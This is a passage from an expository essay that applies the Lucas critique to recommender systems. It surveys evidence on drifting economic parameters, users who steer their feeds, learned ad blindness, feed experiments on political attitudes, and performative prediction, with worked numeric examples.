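A new rule can also hide a relation that has not changed. In the three-equation model described earlier, firms raise inflation by κ = 0.4 for each point of output. Suppose the economy faces demand shocks with a standard deviation of one point and cost shocks with a standard deviation of half a point, each lasting one quarter. If the bank follows φ = 1.25, a regression of inflation on output gives a slope of 0.22. If it follows φ = 3, the slope is 0.02. The stricter bank pushes output down further after a cost shock, which adds quarters of high inflation and low output to the data, and these nearly cancel the upward slope that demand shocks produce. κ is still 0.4, and an economist could recover it by modelling the bank's rule along with the firms. From the regression alone, however, an economist might wrongly conclude that the Phillips curve had disappeared, or that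 the bank could now stimulate output without causing inflation.

### Prices that became less sticky when inflation rose

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, tested the other half of Lucas's argument, that structural parameters stay the same when policy changes. They estimated a DSGE model, the kind central banks use, with quarterly American data from 1955 to 2000. The data covered output, hours worked, consumer prices, the interest rate and the price of investment goods.

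Many models of this kind use Calvo pricing, named after the economist Guillermo Calvo, to make prices move slowly. Each quarter, randomly selected firms may choose a new price, while the others can only adjust their old price for part of past inflation. Treating the probability of selection as a deep parameter means assuming that it doesn't depend on what the central bank does.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let the odds drift. If θ(t) is the chance that a firm loses the lottery in quarter t, then

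log θ(t) = (1 − ρ) log θ + ρ log θ(t−1) + a random shock

where θ is the usual level and ρ is the share of any deviation that carries over to the next quarter. (A cap keeps the chance below 1.) Lucas's own example of drifting parameters was similar, but here θ(t) tends to return to its usual level, and the firms and households in the model know that it moves and plan for this. To estimate the path of θ(t), the economists simulated many possible histories of the economy. As they brought in each quarter of data, they dropped the histories that fitted badly and made copies of those that fitted well.

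With fixed odds of a firm resetting its price, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated θ at 0.91, which means a firm waits about 11 quarters on average to choose a new price. With drifting odds, the wait was long in the late 1950s, fell quickly in the 1960s and began to lengthen again in the late 1970s. It tended to shorten when inflation was rising and lengthen when inflation was falling. Wages showed a similar pattern, though less clearly. An old price costs a firm more when inflation is high, so firms probably choose to reset their prices more often. If so, the odds reflect a decision that shifts with policy and are not a deep parameter. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez concluded that structural parameters are structural "less so than we often claim", and recommended more work on models in which firms decide when to change prices.

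The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. Schorfheide (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, pointed out that prices were most flexible in 1965, many years before the bank's estimated inflation target peaked.

### How a wrong model produces drift

A parameter's estimate can change even if its true value does not. Cogley (2008), in another *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, explained why with a thought experiment. Imagine fitting a DSGE model separately to two very long runs of data, each generated under a different policy rule. If the model is correct, both fits will recover the true tastes and technology, and only the estimated policy rule will differ. If the model is wrong somewhere, no parameter values will make it match the data exactly, so the estimates will be the values that bring it closest. A new policy rule changes the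 data and therefore those values. The changes need not be limited to the part of the model that describes the central bank, so the estimated tastes will usually change too, even if households' actual tastes do not.

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez had given an example of this themselves. They imagined an economy in which people live for two periods, working in the first and living off their savings in the second. The true discount factor, which measures how much people value next period compared with this one, is 0.96. An economist then fits a model with a single household that lives forever. The estimated discount factor comes out above 1, as if people cared more about the future than the present, and it changes whenever population growth does, even though people's patience stays the same. By their formula, the estimate settles at about 1.12 when the population grows by 1% a period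 and at 1.04 when it grows by 5%.

Schorfheide found a similar pattern in real data. In a standard model, the hours H that people work satisfy

H^(1/ν) = (1 − τ) × (W/C) × B^(1 + 1/ν)

where τ is the tax rate on wages, W the wage, C consumption and ν the responsiveness of hours to pay. B stands for people's willingness to work, which nobody can observe, so he calculated it as whatever value made the equation hold in each quarter from 1949 to 2003. After a 1% rise in the tax rate, B rose by about 1%. Taken literally, higher taxes made Americans keener to work. It is more likely that the model leaves something out, such as work in the home or the time it takes to find a job, and that B absorbs the error.

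A platform that infers its users' tastes from their clicks calculates a residual in much the same way. Suppose it starts playing the next video automatically, but its user model doesn't account for the change. People will watch more, and the model's estimate of their taste for video will rise.

Simulations can show how much damage such errors do, because the researcher knows how the simulated economy works. Hurtado's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes two. Cogley and Yagihashi simulated an economy in which firms decide when to change their prices, and fitted a model with the Calvo lottery to the data. Several estimates shifted when the policy rule did, but a government that used the wrong model to set policy would have lost little. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide simulated an economy of households with different incomes and savings, and fitted a model with one representative household.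 The estimated tastes and technology changed with policy, and the model's forecasts were off by much more than its margins of error, so using it to set taxes and spending could lead to seriously bad policy. *Identification Versus Misspecification in New Keynesian Monetary Policy Models* (Adolfson, Laséen and colleagues, 2018) still found misspecification to be a first-order issue in the DSGE models used for monetary policy.

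### The case for stable pricing parameters

Cogley objected more specifically that the evidence on prices came from letting only one parameter drift at a time. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez did this because letting several drift at once took too much computation and 184 quarters of data were too few. The central bank's rule was therefore fixed whenever a pricing parameter could drift. Suppose the bank's stricter rule after 1980 made inflation return to its target faster. A model with a fixed rule could match the data only by changing something else, such as how far firms adjust their prices for past inflation. The estimates would then wrongly show a change in firms' behavior.

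Cogley and Argia Sbordone had tried letting the long-run level of inflation drift while the pricing parameters stayed constant. They looked for a single set of pricing parameters that would fit five years with very different conditions, from the low inflation of 1961 through the peak of the 1970s to the calm of the 1990s and after. The resulting forecasts of inflation, measured relative to its trend, had a correlation of 0.979 with those of an unrestricted VAR. The estimates also implied that the typical price lasts 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that other researchers had found in records of individual prices. When Cogley and Sbordone let the pricing parameters vary between the five years, they found no convincing evidence that the parameters had changed. But the two studies differ in several other ways, and Cogley said that explaining the disagreement would take more work.

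Schorfheide took a third approach, fitting a model with constant parameters separately to three periods. The estimated chance that a firm could not reset its price was 0.78 for 1955–1969, 0.57 for 1970–1979 and 0.79 for 1987–2004. The drop in the 1970s supports Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez. But when he used each set of estimates to predict the effect of a quarter-point cut in interest rates, the trade-off between inflation and output was much the same in all three periods, apparently because other parameters had shifted too. That prediction matters more to a central bank than any one parameter. However, he judged the trade-offs similar because their ranges of uncertainty overlap, and those ranges are wide with fewer than ten years of data for the 1970s.

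### Would a modern model have helped in the 1970s?

Hurtado tested the predictions more directly by working out what policymakers of the period would have predicted with a modern DSGE model. He chose a widely used model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, similar to those at many central banks. He first fitted it to American data from 1948 to 1967, then refitted it repeatedly, adding one more year of data each time. After each fit, he used the model to predict the effects of a one-point cut in interest rates by the Federal Reserve.

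| Data used | Rise in output for each point of extra inflation, first year | Average over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1967 | 2 | about 2.5 |
| 1948–1973 | 1 | 1.4 |

In the late 1960s, the DSGE model would have made an interest-rate cut look like a favorable trade-off. By the end of 1973, after the Federal Reserve had stimulated the economy, the estimated trade-off was only about half as favorable. The trade-off implied by a simple Phillips curve fitted to the same data worsened similarly, so policymakers might have made the same mistake with the structural model as with the reduced-form one. The DSGE model does rule out a permanent trade-off, but Hurtado doubts that this would have stopped a government that wanted a boom before the 1972 election.

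He traced nearly all of the shift to four parameters. One was the stickiness of wages. The other three describe tastes, which the theory treats as fixed: how attached people are to their past level of spending, how readily they postpone spending, and how much more they work when pay rises. The estimate of people's attachment to past spending rose from 0.47 to 0.75 when he added just three years of data. It is hard to believe that a whole nation's habits changed that much, and the rise looks more like the effect of a wrong model.

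Hurtado acknowledged that he could not prove that monetary policy caused the shift, because so much else was happening in those years. He also did not test whether the change was statistically significant, arguing that a policymaker would use the new estimates anyway. That fairly describes how officials behave, but some of the deterioration may have been noise.

His second exercise re-estimated the model on successive 20-year stretches between 1948 and 2011. For 29 of the 36 parameters, the margins of error around the highest and lowest estimates did not overlap. This somewhat overstates how unstable the parameters were, because he compared the two most extreme of dozens of estimates, and some of those will be far apart by chance. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not a formal test.

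### Forecasts that nobody could make

Rational expectations may be the least believable part of these models. John Muth proposed the assumption in 1961 with a simple market in mind, where producers decide how much to make before they know the price. If they understand supply and demand, they can work out the average price to expect. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott later defended the assumption by pointing out that producers who followed any fixed rule of thumb would make persistent, costly errors that they could easily correct.

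Moll (2024) argues in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* that this defence fails once a model contains many different households. Suppose someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage wants to know where interest rates are heading. The interest rate has to balance saving and borrowing across the economy. Households with different incomes and savings respond differently to the same event, so the rate depends on how many households there are of each kind. Under rational expectations, the borrower must therefore forecast the entire distribution of income and wealth, which means knowing how every other household will decide to save. She needs the distribution only because today's interest rate doesn't contain enough information to predict tomorrow's.

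When economists put such a model on a computer, they may have to describe the distribution with 100,000 numbers, all of which enter each household's decision. Mathematicians nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation". Even specialists struggle with it, and Moll thinks it implausible that ordinary households solve it.

Moll proposes that modellers let people forecast prices directly, for example from past prices, and sets three conditions for any replacement for rational expectations. It must make the models easier to solve. It must agree with surveys of what people expect, which show wide disagreement. And people's beliefs in the model must respond when policy changes, or the model will again be open to the Lucas critique. Because of this third condition, an economist can't just put today's survey answers into a model of a future policy. Moll considers learning from experience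 a promising way to meet all three conditions, but does not claim to have a finished alternative. He argues mainly about what is plausible, and does not measure how far people's forecasts fall short or how much the errors matter.

In the previous section's pricing equation, the bank's new rule cut the effect of last month's money growth on prices from 0.28 to 0.09 because firms with rational expectations adjusted at once. If the firms haven't noticed the change, the effect stays at 0.28, and the old regression, not the structural model, predicts prices correctly until they learn the new rule. To predict prices in the meantime, an economist needs to know how quickly the firms learn, which can't be worked out from their costs or the bank's rule.

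The gossip viewer from earlier is in an easier position than Moll's borrower. She can guess from past experience how many more gossip clips will follow if she watches one, without understanding the ranking system. But she too will be slow to notice a new rule.

### Forecasts checked against an experiment

Structural models have done better on narrower questions, such as Todd and Wolpin's forecast of how Mexican families would respond to school payments.

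The Mexican test was easier for the model than any change in Federal Reserve policy would have been. The paid and unpaid families lived in the same country at the same time, so a recession or a rise in oil prices would have affected both groups, whereas in Hurtado's data the change in policy coincided with the upheavals of the 1970s. The payment also had stated terms, so the Mexican families could respond to it without forecasting interest rates or working out what a central bank was doing. And because many families made separate decisions, the data contained far more information about their choices than 184 quarters of national statistics contain about the behavior of a whole economy.

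Even a successful forecast of this kind shows only that the model worked for the change the experiment made. If a government paid every family in the country, fewer children would look for work, employers might offer children higher wages, and some families would then take their children back out of school. A model that treats children's wages as fixed could pass the original test and still be wrong about the national programme.

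A platform can copy the design by fitting a user model to people who see the existing ranking rule, recording its predictions for a different rule, and then trying that rule on a randomly chosen group. If the predictions are accurate, the platform has good evidence that the model can predict the effects of changes of roughly that size over roughly that length of time. It has much less reason to trust the model's predictions for a very different rule. A system that searches for the rule with the highest predicted engagement may well choose a very different one, partly because untested predictions can be far too high.

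## Do people change their behaviour in response to a recommender's algorithm?

Engineers usually train recommenders on the assumption that a user's response depends on the item in front of her and not on the algorithm that chose it:

P(response | user, item, algorithm) = P(response | user, item)

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call a user's behaviour exogenous if it does not depend on which algorithm made the recommendation. Under this assumption, a user who skips a video on YouTube would have skipped it whichever algorithm had recommended it. Lucas attacked the same assumption in economics, where it means that the behavioural parameters θ stay the same whatever the policy rule λ is.

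The assumption can fail because users act strategically, like the gossip viewer who protects her future feed. It can also fail because they learn habits, as when someone who has seen many bad adverts stops looking at adverts. Or it can fail because their tastes and beliefs change. After a month of gossip, they may like it more or believe more of it.

The data can also shift through selection, when the mix of users changes but no individual's behaviour does. Suppose half of a platform's users click on gossip 40% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 25%. If a new algorithm drives away half of the gossip fans, the average falls to 20%, although everyone who stayed clicks as often as before.

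Strategic behaviour, new habits, changed tastes and users leaving can all look like the same drop in clicks in the logs, but they have different consequences if the platform restores the old algorithm. Strategic users will go back to their old behaviour once they notice the change. Habits will take longer to wear off, changed tastes may remain, and the people who left may never return.

### Listeners who steer their recommendations

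When a real platform changes its algorithm, its recommendations change too, so it is hard to tell which change users are reacting to. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a music player that picked songs at random for everybody. They varied only what they told the listeners.

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Half of the participants read that they would get personal recommendations at the end. The others read that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Everyone listened to music for five minutes as they would on Spotify, then for another five. Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, another read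 that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song, and a third received neither message.

On average, people in the "likes" group pressed like or dislike 2.9 more times than people who got no hint, and people in the "time" group pressed 3.0 fewer times. The "likes" group averaged 11.7 presses and the "time" group 6.4. Listeners who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. If listeners' behaviour did not depend on the algorithm, none of these instructions would have changed it.

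Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, since a hint that likes matter could encourage them to press like. Cen and colleagues reply that the "time" group cut back on likes although its instructions never mentioned them, and that nobody saw both descriptions of the study's purpose. These are good answers. But if listeners were trying to shape their recommendations, the hints should have mattered more to those who expected to receive recommendations, and the experiment found no clear sign of this. The researchers suggest that people already believed, from using other services, that likes count most, and that some try to influence recommendations out of habit even when they have nothing to gain. The evidence on listening time was also weak. The hints had no significant effect on average listening time, and their effect on its variation was not significant after correction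 for multiple tests.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering the services they use at home. One wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, and leaves videos playing in an empty room, so that the site can't pigeonhole them. The 47% figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, its ten attempts differed widely, and the question gave examples of steering.

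Steering makes a platform's tests hard to interpret. If a new algorithm brings in more likes, users may be happier with it, or they may be clicking "like" more often to correct it. In the earlier theoretical paper, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry show that steering can help a platform as long as its algorithm stays fixed, because users supply information it would otherwise miss. But when users steer, a forecast of a new algorithm's performance based on data from the old one can be arbitrarily bad. Even giving the platform a more flexible set of user models can make its results worse. The proofs assume that users know exactly how the algorithm works, and they show that such errors are possible without estimating their size on any actual platform.

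### Learning to ignore adverts

Google's search advertising team wanted to know whether seeing poor adverts makes people less likely to click on adverts in general, an effect the team called ads blindness. (The opposite effect, after good adverts, is ads sightedness.) An ordinary A/B test gives one group of users the existing system and another group a new version. The difference in clicks between the groups combines the new version's immediate effect with any effect of what users have learned from it. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found the learned effect so small that ordinary fluctuations in the immediate effect could hide it.

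Their first solution was to give both groups the same adverts after the test ended. Any difference that remained had to come from what the groups had seen before. This worked, but the team had to wait months for an answer. So they added another comparison, which could run during the test. Each day they drew a fresh random sample of users who normally saw A and showed them B for that day only. On any given day,

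learned change = clicks by people used to B, shown B − clicks by people used to A, shown B

Both groups see the same system today, so its immediate effect cancels out.

The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. Each time, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, fast at first and then more slowly, roughly along the curve

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

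The final change L differed from case to case, but the learning rate k was about the same. If half of the change happens in the first month (an illustrative figure), only 28% of it will have happened by the last day of a two-week test.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the same work, traces the learning to the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked, including the pages the adverts led to. The team used this finding to build a model that predicts long-run changes from measures available in a short test. Google changed its advert auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click, and over two years it cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both the business and users, although short tests might have suggested that more adverts meant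 more money.

This is Google's account of its own product, but the experimental design is strong. One weakness is that the experiments tracked browser cookies, not people. If annoyed users delete their cookies more often, the groups will gradually diverge for reasons other than learning. The team thought this unlikely because advert quality reliably predicted the changes and other checks came out as expected.

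Unlike Lucas's economists, Google could create new regimes at will and measure several points on the function θ(λ). But each point took about three months to measure, so the team had what they called "extremely small data". Their model predicted responses to a fairly wide range of changes in which adverts people saw, but changes to the page's design were much harder to model.

### Users who leave

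Some people respond to bad adverts by staying away. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads*, a study of three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page with 10 million users, found up to 6% less traffic from people who had seen intrusive adverts. It still found a reduction over sixty days. A company that looked only at how often visitors click would miss this loss, because people who stay away aren't counted as visitors.

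*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which an Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced its ranked feed with randomly chosen posts for some of the 8 million users in the trial. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the users most interested in them spent less time on the platform. When those users did see a toxic post, they engaged with it more than before. Their response to such posts therefore depended on the algorithm, although recommenders are usually trained on the assumption that it does not. After the algorithm stopped selecting these posts for them, their interest also seems not to have faded, at least during the experiment.

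People may also respond by pursuing their interests on other platforms. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022) describes a trial that hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Participants spent less time on those sites and wrote less toxic posts themselves, but shifted some of their use to platforms outside the trial. An analyst with only one site's logs could mistake this shift for a loss of interest.

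### Do feeds change political opinions?

The best field evidence on whether recommenders change people's beliefs comes from politics, and much of it shows no detectable effect. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. In other experiments with Meta, researchers removed reshared posts, demoted like-minded sources or removed political adverts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes those results as robust nulls too.

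Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, questioned whether switching an algorithm off was the right test of its influence, since people might keep the opinions it had given them. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched feeds and similar users who kept their old one.

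| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

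Switching on had statistically significant effects, and switching off had none. About three times as many people were in the switching-off comparison, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. Neither switch had a significant effect on well-being, on which party people supported, or on affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

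The lasting effect probably works partly through the accounts people follow. X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer from news organizations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. After they had spent the study on the ranked feed, even their chronological feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off does not unfollow those accounts. That could also explain Meta's null results, since its users had already spent years with a ranked feed. But Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the survey did not capture, such as a stronger wish for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

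If the explanation is right, users' behaviour depends on the past ranking rules they experienced as well as the current one, so even a perfect estimate of Lucas's θ(λ) for the current λ would not be enough to predict it. However, following new accounts does not prove that a user's tastes changed, because the user may have liked such accounts all along and only now discovered them. The changes in opinion are better evidence that the users themselves changed, but opinions about Ukraine are not the same as preferences about what to read.

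In 2024, another team of researchers wrote its own ranking algorithm and used a browser extension to rerank hostile and antidemocratic posts in the feeds of 1,256 American users of X. Stray and colleagues report that after ten days with fewer such posts, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties had narrowed by about 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from a short study done at the most heated stage of an election.

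Stray and colleagues' own experiment lasted six months and covered Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts or one that added reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap by 1.5 points and lowered an overall index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even for the feed that added news. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and used Facebook and Reddit a little less but X a little more.

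With ten main outcomes, one result as strong as the fall in polarization could easily arise by chance. Chance is less likely because the estimates for all five algorithms are in the same direction and agree with the earlier experiment on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

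Video recommendations had limited effects on polarization in the short run. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube, manipulating the recommendations to create filter bubbles (a narrow diet of similar content) and "rabbit holes". But participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the experiments provide little evidence about months of viewing. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment that encouraged young American adults to follow particular video creators during the 2024 election. Sustained exposure to progressive-minded creators moved their policy attitudes to the left. The experiment changed whom people followed, not how a platform ranked posts, but its result makes it more plausible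 that the new follows on X mattered.

All of these trials changed the feeds of a small share of users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that users in such a trial still affect one another, so the usual comparison between treated and untreated people does not isolate the effect of the changed feed. A trial also cannot show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and its creators began to write for the new algorithm. Using a local trial to forecast the effects of a national school-payment programme had the same weakness.

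### What simulations can add

Simulations let researchers study thousands of users over many rounds of retraining without risk to anyone, but the researchers have to decide how the users respond. In a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, users had fixed tastes, and the recommender repeatedly retrained on what they chose. Chaney's team concluded that this feedback made users' choices more alike than they would have been with an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. In a 2019 simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user's liking for an item grew each time she used it. Jiang's team attributed the narrowing of interests to the users and concluded that the recommender affected only its speed. But the simulation could not test whether exposure strengthens tastes, because the researchers had assumed that it does.

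Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) rebuilt Chaney's simulation in *Simulation as Experiment* and found that such results can be fragile. Chaney's team paired users whose tastes were similar according to the recommender's current estimates, then measured similarity by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that either had chosen. Winecoff's team at first paired users by their true tastes, which is also reasonable and changed one line among hundreds in the program. When users were paired by estimated tastes, every recommender made them more alike than the ideal one did, but when they were paired by true tastes, two common types of recommender made them less alike. Chaney's and Jiang's results don't directly contradict each other, because Chaney's team measured narrowing by comparing different users with each other, while Jiang's compared each user with her earlier self.

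Winecoff and colleagues still see a use for simple simulations, which can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. Their example is Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, in which a single preference about neighbours produces divided neighbourhoods. Chaney's simulation can likewise show that retraining may make choices more alike even when nobody's tastes change. The size of this effect on a real platform depends on how its users respond.

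Recent simulations often keep users' responses very simple. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach found that adjustments that give less popular items a fairer chance can keep working as a recommender retrains, if they are set up well. In each round, every simulated user picks one of 30 recommended items with equal probability and usually rates it about 4 out of 5. This sensibly isolates changes in the recommender, but these users cannot steer their feeds, learn to ignore recommendations, leave, or come to like something new. To find out whether the adjustments would keep working with real users, the researchers would need response rules measured in experiments like Google's.

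## What happens when a system keeps retraining on data it has influenced?

When a recommender retrains, its new data come from people who have reacted to its earlier predictions. Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. If people trusted a published forecast, they would buy, sell and invest differently, and so change the outcome being forecast.

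### Can a published forecast come true?

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which affect nothing, from public ones, and asked whether a public forecast could still come true. Simon studied elections, in which some voters join the likely winner and others rally to the underdog. In an invented example, publishing a forecast that a candidate will get a share f of the vote gives that candidate a share of 0.66 − 0.2f. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 54%, but a forecast of 55% would come true.

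A forecast that remains correct when people act on it exists whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. A vote share always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. As the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal at some point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who retell this argument in their survey *Performative Prediction*, see it as the start of a revolution in economic theory. The rational expectations that Muth proposed in 1961 also have to remain correct when people act on them.

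If a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app predicts that at least half of them will take it, and all take it otherwise. Any prediction will then be wrong, and if the app retrains on the latest traffic, it will alternate between predicting that everyone will take the road and predicting that no one will.

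A forecast that comes true can also do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient will probably die. The doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, the patient dies, and the prediction looks accurate in the hospital's records.

### Stable points and performative optima

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. They write θ for the parameters of the model in use, so θ now describes the platform, whereas in Lucas's equations it describes the people. D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce when the platform uses model θ. It corresponds to Lucas's function θ(λ) because it describes how people behave under each rule the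 platform might adopt.

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, meaning the penalty for model θ's error on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model θ* for which no other model has a lower expected loss on data from D(θ*), so retraining on those data returns θ*.

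A constructed example shows how the two can differ. A platform uses a single number θ to predict how interested its viewers will be in gossip clips, on a scale where 0 is their average interest in other videos. The higher the prediction, the more gossip the platform shows, and the viewers come to like gossip more and become more alike. Their interest has mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 1 − 0.2θ, for any θ from 0 to 4. The platform measures its loss by squared error, so the best prediction for any fixed set of viewers is their mean interest. Each round of retraining therefore sets θ to the mean that the previous θ produced.

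| Prediction θ | Mean interest | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2 (stable point) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 2.4 (performative optimum) | 2.2 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The squared error is the variance plus the square of the gap between the prediction and the mean, or (1 − 0.5θ)² + 1 − 0.2θ. It is lowest at θ = 2.4. Compared with a prediction of 2, this overestimates viewers' interest by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the error, but the extra gossip makes viewers more alike, which lowers the error by 0.08. Retraining would undo this gain by moving the prediction from 2.4 to 2.2, then to 2.1, and so on back towards 2.

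### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The constant ε measures how sensitive people are to the model. If θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, measured as the average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around the best model, so a large γ means that the data determine the model precisely. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the model changes. If β is large, a small shift in the data can change the next model a lot.

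Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, γ and β are both 2. If viewers' interest roughly follows a bell curve, ε is about 0.5, so the distance should halve each round. In the table, it shrinks from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If people responded more strongly and the mean were 1 + 1.2θ, the predictions would run 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 and keep growing. If the mean were 1 − 1.2θ, they would run 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, swinging more widely each round.

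A second theorem limits the distance between a stable point and a performative optimum:

distance ≤ 2 × L × ε / γ

Here L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The limit can be much larger than the true distance. In the example, if predictions and outcomes never differ by more than 5 points, L is 10 and the limit is 5, although the true distance is 0.4 and the predictions only range from 0 to 4. The theorem is therefore informative mainly when people respond weakly.

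Both theorems require strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upward everywhere. The neural networks in modern recommenders generally don't meet this condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes it by looking at how people respond to changes in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The original framework also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. The experiment on X in the previous section suggests that this assumption can fail, since some users kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed. Other researchers have since extended the theory to populations whose current state depends on their past.

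### Learning and steering

A platform can lower its error by fitting its viewers better or by changing them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two with a simple identity. Let φ be the current model and θ a possible replacement. Then

PR(θ) = error of θ on D(φ) + [error of θ on D(θ) − error of θ on D(φ)]

A platform is learning when it reduces the error on D(φ), the data it has now, and steering when it reduces the part in brackets, which depends on how the data change when the new model replaces the old one. In the example, moving the prediction from 2 to 2.4 raises the error on the current viewers from 0.60 to 0.76. The change in the viewers then lowers the error by 0.20, to 0.56, so the move makes sense only as steering.

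Ordinary retraining also changes viewers, though it isn't designed to. The original viewers had a variance of 1, so no prediction could have had an error below 1 on them. Retraining reduced the error from 2 to 0.60, so at least 0.40 of the improvement came from viewers becoming more alike. A chart of falling error on the platform's dashboard would not show how much of the improvement came from this change. Whether a system goes further and reaches the gain at 2.4 depends on how engineers train it.

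The possible gain also depends on how far the platform can move people. Moritz Hardt and other colleagues call this its performative power, defined as the furthest that any change the platform could make would shift the average user's data. Under certain regularity conditions, the gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. A platform with no performative power can learn but not steer, like a small shop that has to accept the market price. In a simple model of competition, personalized predictions increase a platform's power, and two platforms with interchangeable services have none. Large platforms are seldom interchangeable, since a person who leaves one may lose the accounts she follows and the friends she talks to there.

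### A government that retrained on its own inflation

At a stable point, the platform's data give it no reason to change its model, even if the model is wrong about what would happen under a different one. Thomas Sargent used the same idea to explain the rise and fall of American inflation. In his account, summarized in *The conquest of American inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000), the government believes in a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment. It keeps re-estimating its Phillips curve from past data and sets inflation at the level that is best according to the latest estimate. But as in Lucas's example, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment.

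Some illustrative numbers show how the government can get stuck. Let

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in percent, and suppose the government wants to minimize inflation² + unemployment². Inflation has averaged 5% for years, with small random ups and downs, so people expect 5%. The data then lie on the line

unemployment = 10 − inflation

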